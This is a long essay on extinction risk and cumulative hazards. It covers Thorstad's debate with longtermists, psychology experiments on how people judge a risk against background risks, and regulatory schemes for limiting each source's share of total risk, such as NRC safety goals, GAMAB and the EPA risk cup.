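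Ord relies on this kind of uncertainty in the forum discussion of Thorstad's paper. The nautilus family has lasted about 500 million years, so very low rates of extinction do occur. If humanity had even one chance in 400 of lasting as long, that chance alone would add 1.25 million years to its expected future, more than the million that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed. Ord accepts that the value of reducing the risk falls if the risk stays high, but he describes the change as going from "overwhelming" to just "large".

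If the biological extinction risk is 0.5%, a biosecurity programme that cuts it by 1% lowers the chance of extinction by 0.005 percentage points. Among the 8 billion people alive, that prevents about 400,000 expected deaths at $625,000 each, without counting future generations. The programme would cost far more per life saved than bed nets, which can save a life for about $5,000, but far less than the American controls on phosphorus plants.

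### A one per cent chance of lasting safety

The most direct reply to Thorstad is *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025). He defends longtermism, roughly the view that the best thing people can do now is to benefit the far future. He supposes there is only a 10% chance that humanity could ever reduce extinction risk to almost nothing, and only a 10% chance that, after averting one catastrophe, it would survive everything else until then. Averting the catastrophe is then a hundred times less valuable. But some estimates of the number of future people run to 10<sup>52</sup>, and a hundredth of that is still vast. The probability of a huge future would have to fall as fast as its size grows to cancel this out, and Bentham's Bulldog sees no good reason to be sure that it does.

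Thorstad answered in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). He calls the move a "nontrivial probability gambit", because it assigns a substantial probability to a strong claim without giving much new evidence for it. In the versions of the time of perils that produce huge values, existential risk must be very high now (perhaps 10–20% this century), fall within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and then stay low without exception for a million years or more. Thorstad doesn't think this combination deserves a probability of 1% by default. Anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes, such as one in which everybody is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and he would give that one a probability below 10<sup>−100</sup>.

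The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad had also criticised, replied that this misses the point. *High risk, low reward* calls the arguments for the time of perils inconclusive, but an inconclusive argument may still justify a probability of 1%, which could be enough. He also considers the carols far less credible than the time of perils.

Yetter-Chappell is right that to show that reducing existential risk has modest expected value, Thorstad has to show that lasting safety is very improbable, not just find faults in the arguments for it. But Thorstad is right that the 1% figure needs a defence too. *Extinction risk and longtermism* puts the chance of long-term survival at 5% to 10%, and when a reader asked why, its author answered that it was a subjective judgement. Thorstad and the people he is arguing with already agree on one of his four conditions, that risk is high now,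 so their disagreement is about the other three.

Winning the argument this way would also change what longtermists are claiming. A commenter on *Contra Thorstad* pointed out that the case for reducing risk would then rest on dangerous technology, a large future, and also a technology that could remove all the other dangers if used well. People who don't believe in superintelligence may not accept that last assumption.

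### Removing several risks together

High background risk makes removing one hazard less valuable, but it also makes removing several hazards together worth more than the sum of removing each one alone. Suppose four hazards each pose a 5% risk per century, for a total of 20% if we simply add them, and people can remove each one permanently.

| Hazards removed | Risk per century | Expected centuries of survival |
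|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4 |
| 1 | 15% | 5.7 |
| 2 | 10% | 9 |
| 3 | 5% | 19 |
| 4 | 0% | No limit |

Removing the first hazard adds 1.7 centuries, and removing the third adds ten. An official who assessed each hazard separately against today's background risk would credit each removal with 1.7 centuries, and might reject all four projects even though the whole programme was worthwhile. The panel that approved 24 new technologies because each added only a little risk made the opposite mistake.

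Similarly, if cancer and heart disease are independent, curing both adds more years of life than the combined gains from curing each alone, because each cure gives people more time to benefit from the other. Keyfitz also suggested that both diseases might result from ageing cells. In that case, curing either alone might make little difference, and doctors should tackle ageing itself.

Thorstad's own formulas show the same increasing returns. At a risk of 20%, cutting the risk by 10% in every century is worth five-ninths of a century, while cutting it by 90% is worth 45 centuries. The second cut is nine times as large and 81 times as valuable. But every later generation would have to keep the risk down, which would be difficult. If humanity aims for an average risk of one in a million per century and one generation runs a risk of one in ten, about 100,000 generations would have to run no risk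 to make up for it. Ord has suggested a constitution for humanity that would give each generation a shrinking share of a fixed budget of existential risk. Such a constitution would be hard to enforce because each generation has little power to monitor or punish later ones, a problem Thorstad raises about coordination between generations in general.

### Why this is no licence to add a risk

The formula *d* × *v*/*r* applies to increases in risk as well as cuts. Adding one percentage point to this century's risk loses one century's worth of value if the total risk is 1%, but only a twentieth of that if it is 20%. Someone might conclude that dangerous experiments are more acceptable when the world is already dangerous.

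Losing a twentieth of a century still means losing 50 billion years of life for a population of ten billion. For the 8 billion people alive now, an extra percentage point of extinction risk means up to 80 million expected deaths, however short humanity's future would otherwise be. A new technology also rarely disappears after a hundred years. If it raises the risk from 20% to 21% in every century, the expected loss is about a quarter of a century's value, five times the loss from raising the risk for only one century.

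Declining to pay for protection is also different from creating a danger. A government that finds biosecurity too expensive can save more people by spending the money on bed nets instead. A company that adds a risk of extinction doesn't free any money for bed nets, and it exposes people to a danger they never agreed to. Similarly, curing cancer in a man with a failing heart may add only a few months to his life, but that wouldn't justify letting a factory give him cancer.

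The mathematician Jean d'Alembert made a related point against Bernoulli. He agreed that people should promote inoculation, but he did not think life expectancy alone could settle the matter. In Gosztonyi's account, d'Alembert imagined a father deciding whether to inoculate his son. If the boy died within weeks, the father would have helped to cause his death and would find no comfort in the favourable statistics. Inoculation did at least protect the same child who ran the risk.

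### How likely safety would have to be

Some of this dispute can be turned into numbers. Take the biosecurity programme at its cost of $1,000 per year of life, with a biological risk of 0.5%, a total risk of 20% and protection for this century only. To match charities that charge $100, it would have to be ten times as valuable as the constant-risk model implies. Suppose risk either stays at 20% forever or falls after a time of perils. For the programme to match the charities, the second possibility needs at least this probability:

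| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.1% | 5.7% | 34% | Impossible |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 3.4% | 31% |

A 1% chance of lasting safety would therefore be enough only if the danger passed quickly and the later risk were about one in 10,000 per century or lower. The chance needed also depends on the biological risk. If that risk is 0.005%, one of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lower estimates, even the most favourable entry rises from 0.6% to 62%.

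Researchers could narrow these ranges by establishing which dangers recur every century and which humanity faces only once, and whether institutions founded to reduce risk keep working after their founders die. Someone also needs to examine the AI route to safety as closely as Thorstad examined the others. A long future is also worth less if few people live in it. Thorstad cites projections by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which birth rates stay low and at most about 30 billion more people are ever born. Even if each of them lived a hundred years, the future would contain only as much life as three centuries with a population of ten billion. Reducing extinction risk could not make the future worth more than that unless birth rates recovered.

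Evidence can't settle what to do about very small probabilities. If the risk fell to one in a million per century after two dangerous centuries, the programme would match the charities even if such a future had only a 1 in 18,000 chance of happening. But the chance of the $250 billion securing that future would then be about 2 in a billion. The mathematician Émile Borel recommended ignoring probabilities of around one in a million, which would rule the programme out, though the philosopher Bradley Monton's threshold of 5 in 10<sup>16</sup> wouldn't exclude it.

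## How people judge a risk when others are set beside it

In Thorstad's model, large background risks are a reason to care less about any one extinction threat, because they shorten the future that would be saved. This reason doesn't apply when the harm is the death of people alive now and the survivors can expect to live on. But psychologists have found that many people still value saving a fixed number of lives less when more lives are at risk. They have also studied whether people notice small risks adding up, and how audiences react when an official compares a new danger with an old one.

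### The same lives in a larger disaster

In 1994 more than a million refugees fled from Rwanda to Zaire, where many caught cholera. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, asked 54 students to imagine that they were officials of a small country choosing what to fund. Two of the programmes would each supply clean water and save 4,500 refugees, one in a camp of 11,000 and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students rated each of these separately against a programme for roads or jobs at home, on a scale from −6 to +6 where positive numbers favoured the refugees. The programme for the small camp averaged 0.45 and the one for the large camp −0.20. When asked to compare the two camps directly, 44% of the students said it was better to save the 4,500 in the small camp, 42% saw no difference, and 14% preferred the large camp.

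Few students mentioned the concerns that could make it sensible to prefer the small camp. Only one mentioned that a little water in a huge and desperate camp might start a riot. Seven mentioned that the people saved by the water might catch cholera again, but some of them gave this as a reason to help the large camp.

In a second study, 162 students rated the benefit of sending a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 people alive each day. The plane would meet 45% of the need in a small camp and 2% in a large one. The students rated the benefit at 6.46 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones, on a scale from 0 to 8. They would have sent the plane to the small camps 93% of the time and to the large ones 59% of the time. These figures exclude the 17% of students who wrongly thought the plane would save more people in a small camp.

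For the third study, 165 students played the head of a charity with $10 million to give to a medical institution. They said how many lives a new treatment would have to save in a year to deserve the money. About 65% demanded more lives when the disease was more common, and these were their median answers:

| Yearly deaths from the disease | Lives the treatment had to save | As a share of the deaths |
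|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 9,000 | 60% |
| 160,000 | 60,000 | 38% |
| 290,000 | 100,000 | 34% |

Most of these students lowered the percentage for the more common diseases, but not by nearly enough to keep the number of lives the same. Another 28% of the students asked for the same number of lives whatever the disease, and their median was only 100.

The effect shrank when the same students saw how many people each treatment would save and ranked the treatments side by side. One would save 10,000 of 15,000 people, another 15,000 of 160,000, and the last 20,000 of 290,000. Most students ranked the treatments by the number of lives, and only about 16% ranked them by the share. (The paper's percentages for this task add up to more than 100, so at least one must be a misprint.)

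Baron (1997), in *Confusion of Relative and Absolute Risk in Valuation*, found a similar pattern in what people would pay. Subjects offered less for government medical insurance against a disease when it had more incurable patients, even though the number of curable patients stayed the same. In another experiment, subjects offered the same amount whether Baron described the benefit as a percentage or as a number of lives, although they knew some risks were more common than others. Baron thinks people confuse proportions with differences, as readers of the 1995 pill warning may have.

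In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated the first two refugee studies with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. The study with the plane replicated both times. With the other factors set aside, camp size accounted for 62% of the variation in one repeat and 24% in the other, compared with 55% in the original. The first study failed to replicate all three times, and people instead preferred to save lives in the larger camp. FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists no other attempt.

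The effect seems real and often large when people rate one rescue at a time, but the evidence doesn't establish a general law of how people value lives. Ziano and colleagues suggest that the method of comparison may matter, and so may people's knowledge, politics and wish to put their own country first. The first study, unlike the second, made people choose between refugees and their fellow citizens.

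### Two deaths out of four, or out of 1,700

In 1987 a toddler called Jessica McClure spent 58 hours trapped in a well in the United States, and strangers later gave her family more than $700,000. The same money spent on preventive care might have saved more children, but nobody could have identified them. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, considered four reasons why people do more for a victim they can identify. The victim's story is vivid. She is certain to die without help, while other deaths are only probable. People decide whether to help her after the accident, not before it. She is also the whole group at risk, so saving her saves 100% of it. They tested these factors in two studies, using scenarios with each factor either present or absent, and concluded that the last factor mattered most.

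Bartels and Burnett (2011) describe one of the tests, about a programme that would save two pedestrians a year. People who read that these were two of the four who die each year at a particular intersection rated the programme more highly than people who read that they were two of the 1,700 who die in car accidents in Pennsylvania. A road-safety official could truthfully use either description, just as someone could compare a thousand new deaths with all deaths or with deaths from a rare cause.

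Jenni and Loewenstein point out that anyone can choose a reference group of almost any size for almost any hazard. They write that it probably makes no sense to treat a disease that kills everyone in a susceptible tenth of the population differently from one that kills a tenth of everyone. But they allow that some groups may matter in themselves. Even after careful thought, many people would think it worse for a disease to wipe out one family than to kill the same number of strangers around the country.

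A related explanation comes from research on the senses. A candle makes a much bigger difference in a dark room than in a bright one, and perceived brightness grows more slowly than the light. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged the death tolls of wars similarly. The perceived size of a war grew with the number of deaths raised to the power 0.32, so a war with nine times as many deaths seemed only about twice as large. (The paper says three times, but this doesn't fit the exponent.) This insensitivity depended heavily on the wording. When people read the same tolls as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, making their judgements almost proportional to the numbers.

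In an article for the British Academy, the psychologist Olivola proposes that people judge a death toll against the tolls they are used to seeing. Most fatal events kill few people, so people remember many tolls between 5 and 50 but almost none between 50,005 and 50,050, which makes the first difference seem larger. The model predicts that a medium-sized disaster will shock people more in countries unused to mass deaths, such as Britain. If this is right, existing hazards affect how bad a new one seems even when nobody mentions them.

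Considering something as part of a larger whole can also change how much people value it. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, reviews an experiment in which people offered about as much for better rescue equipment as other people offered for a whole programme of disaster preparedness that included the equipment. But those who first priced the whole programme then offered far less for the equipment alone. In a later experiment, researchers started with a broad range of public goods and narrowed it in steps, and by the end people offered 1/300 of what others would pay for the same good on its own. Offers also barely rise with the amount of safety. In a study of car safety devices, people would pay only 20% more to remove a risk of 12 in 100,000 than one of 4 in 100,000.

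### Forty thousand car trips

In the United States of the 1970s and early 1980s, fewer than one driver in five wore a seat belt, despite advertising campaigns and buzzers in cars. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, suggest that drivers were thinking about one trip at a time. A trip carried about 1 chance in 3.5 million of a fatal accident and 1 in 100,000 of a disabling injury, so leaving the belt off could seem quite reasonable. But an American who drove for 50 years would make about 40,000 trips. Over that many, the chance of death comes to about 1%, and the chance of at least one disabling injury is

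1 − (1 − 0.00001)<sup>40,000</sup>,

which is 33%.

In 1978 the same three researchers told some people the risk of a single car trip and others the risk over a lifetime of driving. Those told the lifetime risk were more favourable towards seat belts and air bags. Later studies cited by Slovic and colleagues suggest that television and radio messages based on lifetime risk can also get more drivers to wear seat belts.

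This shows that the period over which a risk is stated affects people's choices, but it doesn't quite show that they had underestimated the lifetime risk. They may have just reacted to a bigger number. The lifetime figure also leaves out the time spent fastening the belt. At five seconds a trip, 40,000 trips would take about 56 hours. A driver who thinks five seconds is too long to spend on safety for one trip should, to be consistent, think 56 hours is too long for a lifetime of trips. Most people would probably give up 56 hours to greatly reduce a one-in-three chance of disability, which suggests that the lifetime view is the better guide to what they want.

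Slovic and colleagues found similar behaviour with floods. The American government subsidised flood insurance heavily, but few homeowners bought it. Most homeowners surveyed did not expect the government to rescue them, and most seemed not to have thought about how they would recover. In laboratory experiments, people preferred to insure against small, likely losses and often turned down insurance against large, unlikely ones, although insurance is best suited to the latter. They said they were not inclined to worry about low probabilities. Slovic and colleagues find this understandable, because people have only a "finite reservoir of concern" and could not live productively if they worried about every remote danger.

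In the laboratory, people judged a disaster more likely when they considered it over a longer period. If people ignore any risk below some threshold, a regulator who describes each new hazard by its yearly risk could keep every hazard below that threshold while the cumulative risk grew large.

### What people miss in a list of hazards

To judge total risk, people also have to notice which hazards are missing. Slovic and colleagues showed people a diagram of everything that might stop a car from starting and asked how complete it was. Others saw a version with half of the causes removed and judged it about as complete as the first group judged the full one. Mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience were about as insensitive to the missing causes. For the same reason, people may mistake a list of hazards with percentages beside them for the total risk.

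People also prefer removing one hazard completely to reducing several by the same amount overall. In another experiment, some students read about a disease that would strike 20% of the population and a vaccine that protected half of those who took it. Others read about two strains of the disease, each of which would strike 10%, and a vaccine that gave complete protection against one strain and none against the other. Both vaccines cut a person's risk from 20% to 10%, but 57% of the students who read about the second vaccine said they would take it, compared with 40% of those who read about the first.

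Elga and colleagues found that people divided money too evenly among several disasters, which would reduce every hazard slightly. The students in the vaccine experiment instead liked the idea of removing one hazard entirely. The findings don't contradict each other, because the tasks were different, but they suggest that a government can't assume people will always err in the same direction. Elga and colleagues suggest showing the total under each plan, which might help with both problems.

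### Comparisons at a public meeting

Comparisons also affect how people see the official who makes them. In 1988 Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic wrote a manual for managers of American chemical plants. Its chapter on risk comparisons, which begins with a section called *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, ranks comparisons by how readily the plant's neighbours are likely to accept them. These are some of the kinds in each rank:

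| Rank | Kind of comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same risk at two times, or against a legal standard | Emissions are 40% less risky than before the plant installed scrubbers |
| 2 | Doing something against not doing it, or two solutions to one problem | Burning waste against burying it |
| 3 | One source of a harm against all its sources | Yearly lung cancers in the community would rise from 500 to 500.15 |
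| 4 | Risk against cost or benefit, or against one other cause of the same disease | Emissions against natural radon |
| 5 | Unrelated risks | Emissions against driving to the meeting |

The manual warns that the last kind of comparison is "almost guaranteed to provoke outrage" unless the audience already trusts the speaker. The manager seems to be telling people that if they drive or smoke, they have no right to object to the plant. Peanut butter may be an even worse example, because parents don't think of it as dangerous and will probably find the manager patronising.

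The ranking orders comparisons by how readily listeners will accept them, not by how much they help listeners decide. A comparison with a legal standard is in the top rank, though it gives no information about total risk or the alternatives. The comparison between burning waste and burying it is only in the second rank, though that is the choice the community faces. The third-rank figure of 500.15 cancers looks trivial, but if a thousand similar communities had such a plant, there would be 150 more cases a year.

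Covello, Sandman and Slovic based their ranking on experience rather than an experiment. Roth and colleagues tested it in 1990, in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, by asking four groups of people to judge 14 example statements from the manual. The groups' judgements of how acceptable the statements were did not correlate with the manual's predictions. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the ranking to forecast reactions. But it doesn't show that the comparison with driving is harmless, since people who judge statements on paper have less reason for anger than people who live beside the plant.

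The appendix to the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) manual reprints the *Reactor Safety Study*'s table of everyday risks and Wilson's list of one-in-a-million activities. Each has a warning under it that using the data for comparisons "can damage your credibility". The notes also give technical reasons for caution. Tornadoes kill about 0.4 Americans per million each year, but 2.2 per million in the Midwest. Driving home at speed just before dawn is about a hundred times as dangerous as driving to the supermarket, so the average risk of driving applies to hardly any trip.

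Comparing a new risk with a familiar one can mislead people who don't know how large the familiar risk is. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which people were told that cars killed 50,000 Americans a year, then asked to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. They overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. Telling these people that a new hazard is a tenth as deadly as diabetes will give them the wrong idea of how many people it kills. The National Academies recommend comparing a risk with several others, so that a mistake about one of them matters less.

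People may also think the familiar risk is too high. When Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 survey of 30 activities, the participants who had rated risks said that, on average, motor vehicles would have to be about eight times safer to be acceptable. If an official says a product is as safe as driving, the audience may therefore conclude that it is about eight times too dangerous.

### Leaving out the people who escape harm

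A graph can make a small risk look large. Stone, Sieck and colleagues (2003), in *Foreground:background salience*, told students that 30 in 5,000 people using an ordinary $2.29 toothpaste would get serious gum disease, compared with 15 in 5,000 using an improved one. They then asked how much the students would pay for the improved toothpaste. The first experiment had 269 students and the second 414, and each student saw the risk in only one format.

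| How the students saw the risk | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | $3.39 | $3.23 |
| Picture of the people harmed | $3.60 | $3.94 |
| Picture of the people harmed and everyone at risk | $2.99 | $3.12 |

Stone and colleagues' first experiment used asterisks to show the people harmed and a pie chart to show everyone. The difference in results between asterisks and numbers was small enough to be due to chance. The thin slices of pie were also hard to read, so students may not have known how many people got the disease. The second experiment therefore used bar graphs with the figures printed on them. Students who saw bars only for the 30 and 15 people harmed offered $1.65 more for the safer toothpaste than the price of the ordinary one, while students who saw those people as a small part of a bar for all 5,000 offered 83 cents more.

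Both graphs are accurate. The first emphasises that the improved toothpaste halves the risk, and the second emphasises that the risk falls from 0.6% to 0.3%. A company selling a safer product would have reason to choose the first graph, and a company defending a dangerous product would have reason to choose the second. The students spent no real money in these experiments, and Stone and colleagues note that they never directly tested whether the prominence of the picture made the difference. But the students also rated the reduction itself as larger when they saw only the people harmed, which suggests that the graph changed how big the benefit looked.

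### Dread and the unknown

Experts' ratings of a hazard's risk closely follow the number of people it kills each year. Slovic and colleagues found that lay people can estimate yearly deaths fairly well, but that their ratings of risk also depend on other things. Participants in the 1978 survey also rated each activity on nine characteristics, such as whether the risk is voluntary and whether scientists understand it. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers could summarise them with two dimensions. Dread risk covers hazards that frighten people at a gut level and could kill many at once. In later studies, it also covers hazards that people can't control. Unknown risk covers hazards that are new, poorly understood and slow to show their effects.

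Fox-Glassman and Weber put the same questions to Americans online in August 2013 and analysed 75 sets of answers. The ranking of the 30 risks had hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two surveys, and the same two dimensions still explained it. Dread had become more influential. The ratings for three of the technologies show why a comparison between them can irritate people:

| | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | Contraceptives |
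|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk (safest activity = 10) | 64 | 50 | 17 |
| Dread, from 1 (common) to 7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Catastrophe, from 1 (kills one at a time) to 7 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| Personal control, from 1 (none) to 7 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 4.9 |

Other results changed. In 1978, half of the judgements were that a risk should be lower, compared with only about a quarter in 2013. The 1978 participants also accepted somewhat more risk from activities with greater benefits, as Starr would have expected, but the 2013 participants did not. One survey had 75 people and the other had 76, all of them members of a single organisation or their spouses, so it is hard to tell whether Americans changed their minds or the researchers asked different sorts of people.

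People can reasonably care about more than the death rate, including whether they agreed to a risk, who gets the benefit and whether a whole town could die at once. A comparison of death rates leaves these out. A conflict over a chemical plant may also be about who bears the danger, in which case more accurate numbers won't settle it.

Even an accident that hurts nobody can be a good reason for alarm. Slovic and colleagues found that people take an accident more seriously when they see it as a sign of worse ones to come. Suppose engineers say that a new kind of reactor has a 1-in-a-million chance of melting down each year, and a neighbour thinks there is a 1% chance that they are badly wrong and the real figure is 1 in 1,000. If the reactor melts down in its first year, the neighbour should then be about 91% sure that the engineers were wrong. People learn almost nothing new about cars from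 another car crash. Dread and uncertainty can therefore be sensible responses to a hazard whose risk nobody has been able to measure.

Lay people can have good reasons for what they value and still be badly mistaken about the facts. In one study, when people gave odds of 100 to 1 or more that they knew which of two causes of death was more common, they were wrong about one time in eight. Experts who have to rely on judgement are overconfident too.

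### From refugee camps to extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings that AI might wipe out humanity reduce people's concern about the harm it does now, such as biased decisions. The warnings could have this effect if people had a fixed amount of concern to divide among risks. In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, people read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Overall, participants were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

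This is good evidence that a few headlines do not reduce people's other worries. It doesn't show what happens after years of such warnings, or when a government has to divide a fixed budget. It also leaves open the question that matters most when comparing a new risk with existing ones, which is whether people care less about a threat from AI after hearing that pandemics and nuclear war might destroy humanity anyway.

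The evidence that people judge by proportions instead of numbers comes from studies of refugees, diseases and road deaths, and the evidence on how they judge risks that add up comes from studies of seat belts and insurance. Applying either to extinction is a guess, and the findings suggest different reactions. If Jenni and Loewenstein are right, people will care intensely about extinction because the victims are 100% of the group. But if people look at each source's share of the total danger instead, a technology that adds one percentage point to a 20% risk may seem unimportant. If they ignore low probabilities, they may not think about the technology at all.

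An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would describe a technology with a 1% chance of causing human extinction this century and ask each participant whether to permit it and how much tax they would pay to prevent it. Some participants would be told that all other hazards together pose a 1% risk of extinction, and others that the figure is 20%. Everyone would also read that humanity will be safe after this century, so nobody would have good reason to discount the future as Thorstad does.

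If the hazards are independent, under those conditions the technology adds 0.99 percentage points to the lower background risk and 0.8 points to the higher one, so concern should fall by about a fifth at most. A much larger fall would mean that people were judging the new risk by its share of the total. Other participants would answer the same questions about a factory that might destroy a single town, to test whether extinction is a special case. Since the refugee studies gave opposite results with different procedures, some participants should judge one technology alone and others several side by side.

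## Whether a limit on each source keeps the total down

Most regulators decide about one plant, product or launch at a time, although they could track a growing total that people may struggle to notice. They give each one a source limit, a ceiling on the risk or exposure it may cause. Whether these limits hold down total risk depends on how regulators choose the ceiling and how many sources there are. Some regulators base the ceiling on risks people already run. Some set a total and divide it among the sources, and others limit each source but not the number of sources.

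### A thousandth of the existing risk

In 1979, soon after the accident at Three Mile Island, the expert committee that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) urged it to set numerical safety goals for reactors. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces the debate from then to the 1986 policy, which has two objectives. For people living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

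NRC staff usually take the existing risks as 5 in 10,000 a year for accidents and 2 in 1,000 for cancer, which makes the allowances 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million. But an allowance set as a percentage of an existing risk grows when that risk grows. The rate of accidental deaths recorded on American death certificates rose from about 34 per 100,000 people in 1992 to about 68 in 2022, mostly because far more people died of drug overdoses, which usually count as accidents.

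| Accident rate used | Existing risk (per million a year) | Reactor allowance at 0.1% (per million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 340 | 0.34 |
| NRC staff's usual figure | 500 | 0.50 |
| 2022 | 680 | 0.68 |

Recalculating the allowance every year would have let reactors become twice as dangerous to their neighbours over those three decades, because drug deaths raised the accident death rate. The staff instead keep using the same fixed numbers, so the comparison with other accidents helped to choose the limit but has had little effect on it since. That seems the better way to use such a comparison.

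The 0.1% limit applies to a single plant, not to everything that might kill its neighbours. Ten hazards that each used the same allowance would add 1% to the existing risk, and a thousand would double it. The NRC's advisers did consider this problem within a plant. In 1985 they supported the principle that no single major issue or accident should take up more than about 10% of an objective, because a reactor can fail in many ways and the objective has to cover them all. Neighbours also face risks from many industries, but no one divided the allowance among those.

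The objectives limit the risk to an individual, so they don't limit the number of deaths either. A plant that gives each neighbour a 2-in-a-million yearly risk of fatal cancer would cause 0.02 expected deaths a year among 10,000 people and 2 among a million, and it would pass in both cases. Whether a plant passes also depends on the area chosen. The NRC first proposed to average the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles of a plant, but its advisers preferred 10 miles. The 50-mile circle covers 25 times the area of the 10-mile one, so the low risk to people far away could pull down the average while people at the fence faced a much higher risk.

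The policy also sets a qualitative goal that nuclear power should be about as safe as competing ways of generating electricity, or safer. In 1980 the advisers estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly a year's output from a large plant. For the same output from a reactor, they proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a target below two. A reactor at the upper limit that replaces a coal plant lowers total deaths or leaves them about the same. A reactor that meets the same limit but supplies new demand, such as a data centre's, adds as many as 10 deaths for that output.

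### At least as safe as the old train

European railways have a principle from France that deals with replacement directly, called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good"). A new transport system's overall risk must be no higher than that of an equivalent existing system. The European rail standard EN 50126 describes GAMAB as one of several ways to decide how much risk is tolerable.

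GAMAB avoids the moving-baseline problem, in which every approval increases the risk allowed next time. Each new train must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces, so the permitted risk can't rise. Because the old train goes out of service, the new train's risk replaces the old risk instead of adding to it.

This works less well when traffic grows. Suppose an old line carries 10 million passengers a year and kills one of them. A new line with the same risk per passenger carries 30 million and kills three. Whether that raises total deaths depends on how the extra 20 million would otherwise have travelled. If they would have driven, the new line probably saves lives, but GAMAB doesn't require anyone to check whether they would have. The word "globally" also lets an engineer accept more danger at level crossings in exchange for less on board, which moves some of the risk from passengers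 to motorists.

The larger problem is that GAMAB needs a predecessor for comparison. The first passenger railway had none, and neither does any technology that does something new. Its designers would have to choose an "equivalent" system, and that choice would largely determine whether the technology met the standard.

### Twenty systems for every child

The same rail standard describes another principle, minimum endogenous mortality, which divides up a total. It starts from the age group with the lowest death rate in developed countries, children between 5 and 15, and puts that rate at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new transport system should not add significantly to it. The usual reading is that a person may be exposed to about 20 technical systems, so each may cause a risk of at most

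0.0002 / 20 = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000 a year.

Basing the limit on the safest age group makes it stricter than basing it on the whole population's average, since old people die at far higher rates. But a limit on each system keeps the total within the reference rate only if a person is exposed to no more than about 20 systems. If a child is exposed to 60 systems at the limit, the total is 6 in 10,000, three times the reference rate. The rule makes no one responsible for keeping the total down, and no authority counts the systems.

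The 2 in 10,000 figure is also becoming outdated. In the United States, the death rate from all causes for children aged 5 to 14 is now about 15 per 100,000, and it is lower in much of western Europe. A twentieth of the American rate would be 0.75 per 100,000. Unlike a percentage of current risk, a fixed reference has the advantage of not loosening when life gets more dangerous, but it also doesn't tighten as life gets safer.

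### Shares of a dose

A total limit is easier to divide among sources when their doses add up in the body, as they do with radiation. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow, recommends that members of the public receive no more than 1 millisievert a year from all regulated sources together, excluding natural radiation and medical treatment. To keep the total below that, regulators set a lower limit, called a dose constraint, for each source. Britain uses 0.3 millisieverts a year for a new source. A person who received that much from each of three sources would get 0.9 millisieverts, and a fourth such source would put them over the limit.

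Regulators of drinking water do something similar with chemicals that also reach people through food and air. In its 2011 guidelines, the World Health Organization started from a tolerable nickel intake of 12 micrograms a day per kilogram of body weight, or 720 micrograms for a 60-kilogram adult. It allotted 20% of that, 144 micrograms, to water and left the other 80% for food and everything else. Assuming an adult drinks two litres of water a day, the limit came to 72 micrograms per litre, which the organization rounded to 70. American regulators also commonly start with 20% for water when they know little about the other sources, and allow up to 80% when they know a lot.

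The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 made the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) do this for pesticides. Officials and farmers called the result the "risk cup". The cup holds the largest exposure that the EPA considers safe, and each use of a pesticide fills part of it. The EPA must count residues in food and drinking water together with exposure around the home. It must also consider the combined effect of pesticides that harm the body in the same way, and normally add a tenfold margin of safety for children.

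Suppose, with invented figures, that the cup holds 100 units and that a pesticide's residues in food take up 60, its residues in water 15 and household sprays 20. A new use on strawberries that adds 10 would raise the total from 95 to 105. The residue on the strawberries alone would be harmless by any ordinary standard, but the EPA would have to refuse the new use unless the maker gave up another one. Something like this happened in 2000, when the makers of chlorpyrifos, an insecticide, agreed with the EPA to end nearly all its household uses while most farm uses continued.

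| Scheme | Total | Ceiling for one source | Sources at the ceiling that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum endogenous mortality | 2 in 10,000 deaths a year | 1 in 100,000 | 20 |
| Radiation, with Britain's constraint | 1 millisievert a year | 0.3 millisieverts | 3 |
| Nickel, with water's share | 12 micrograms per kilogram a day | 20% | 5 |
| Risk cup | The largest exposure considered safe | None fixed | As many as fit |

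The risk cup is the strictest of these schemes because the EPA adds up exposures before it approves each use. But it doesn't count the pesticides farmworkers absorb at work, though they often have the highest exposures. Two pesticides that harm the body in different ways also each get a full cup.

### American radiation limits in 2026

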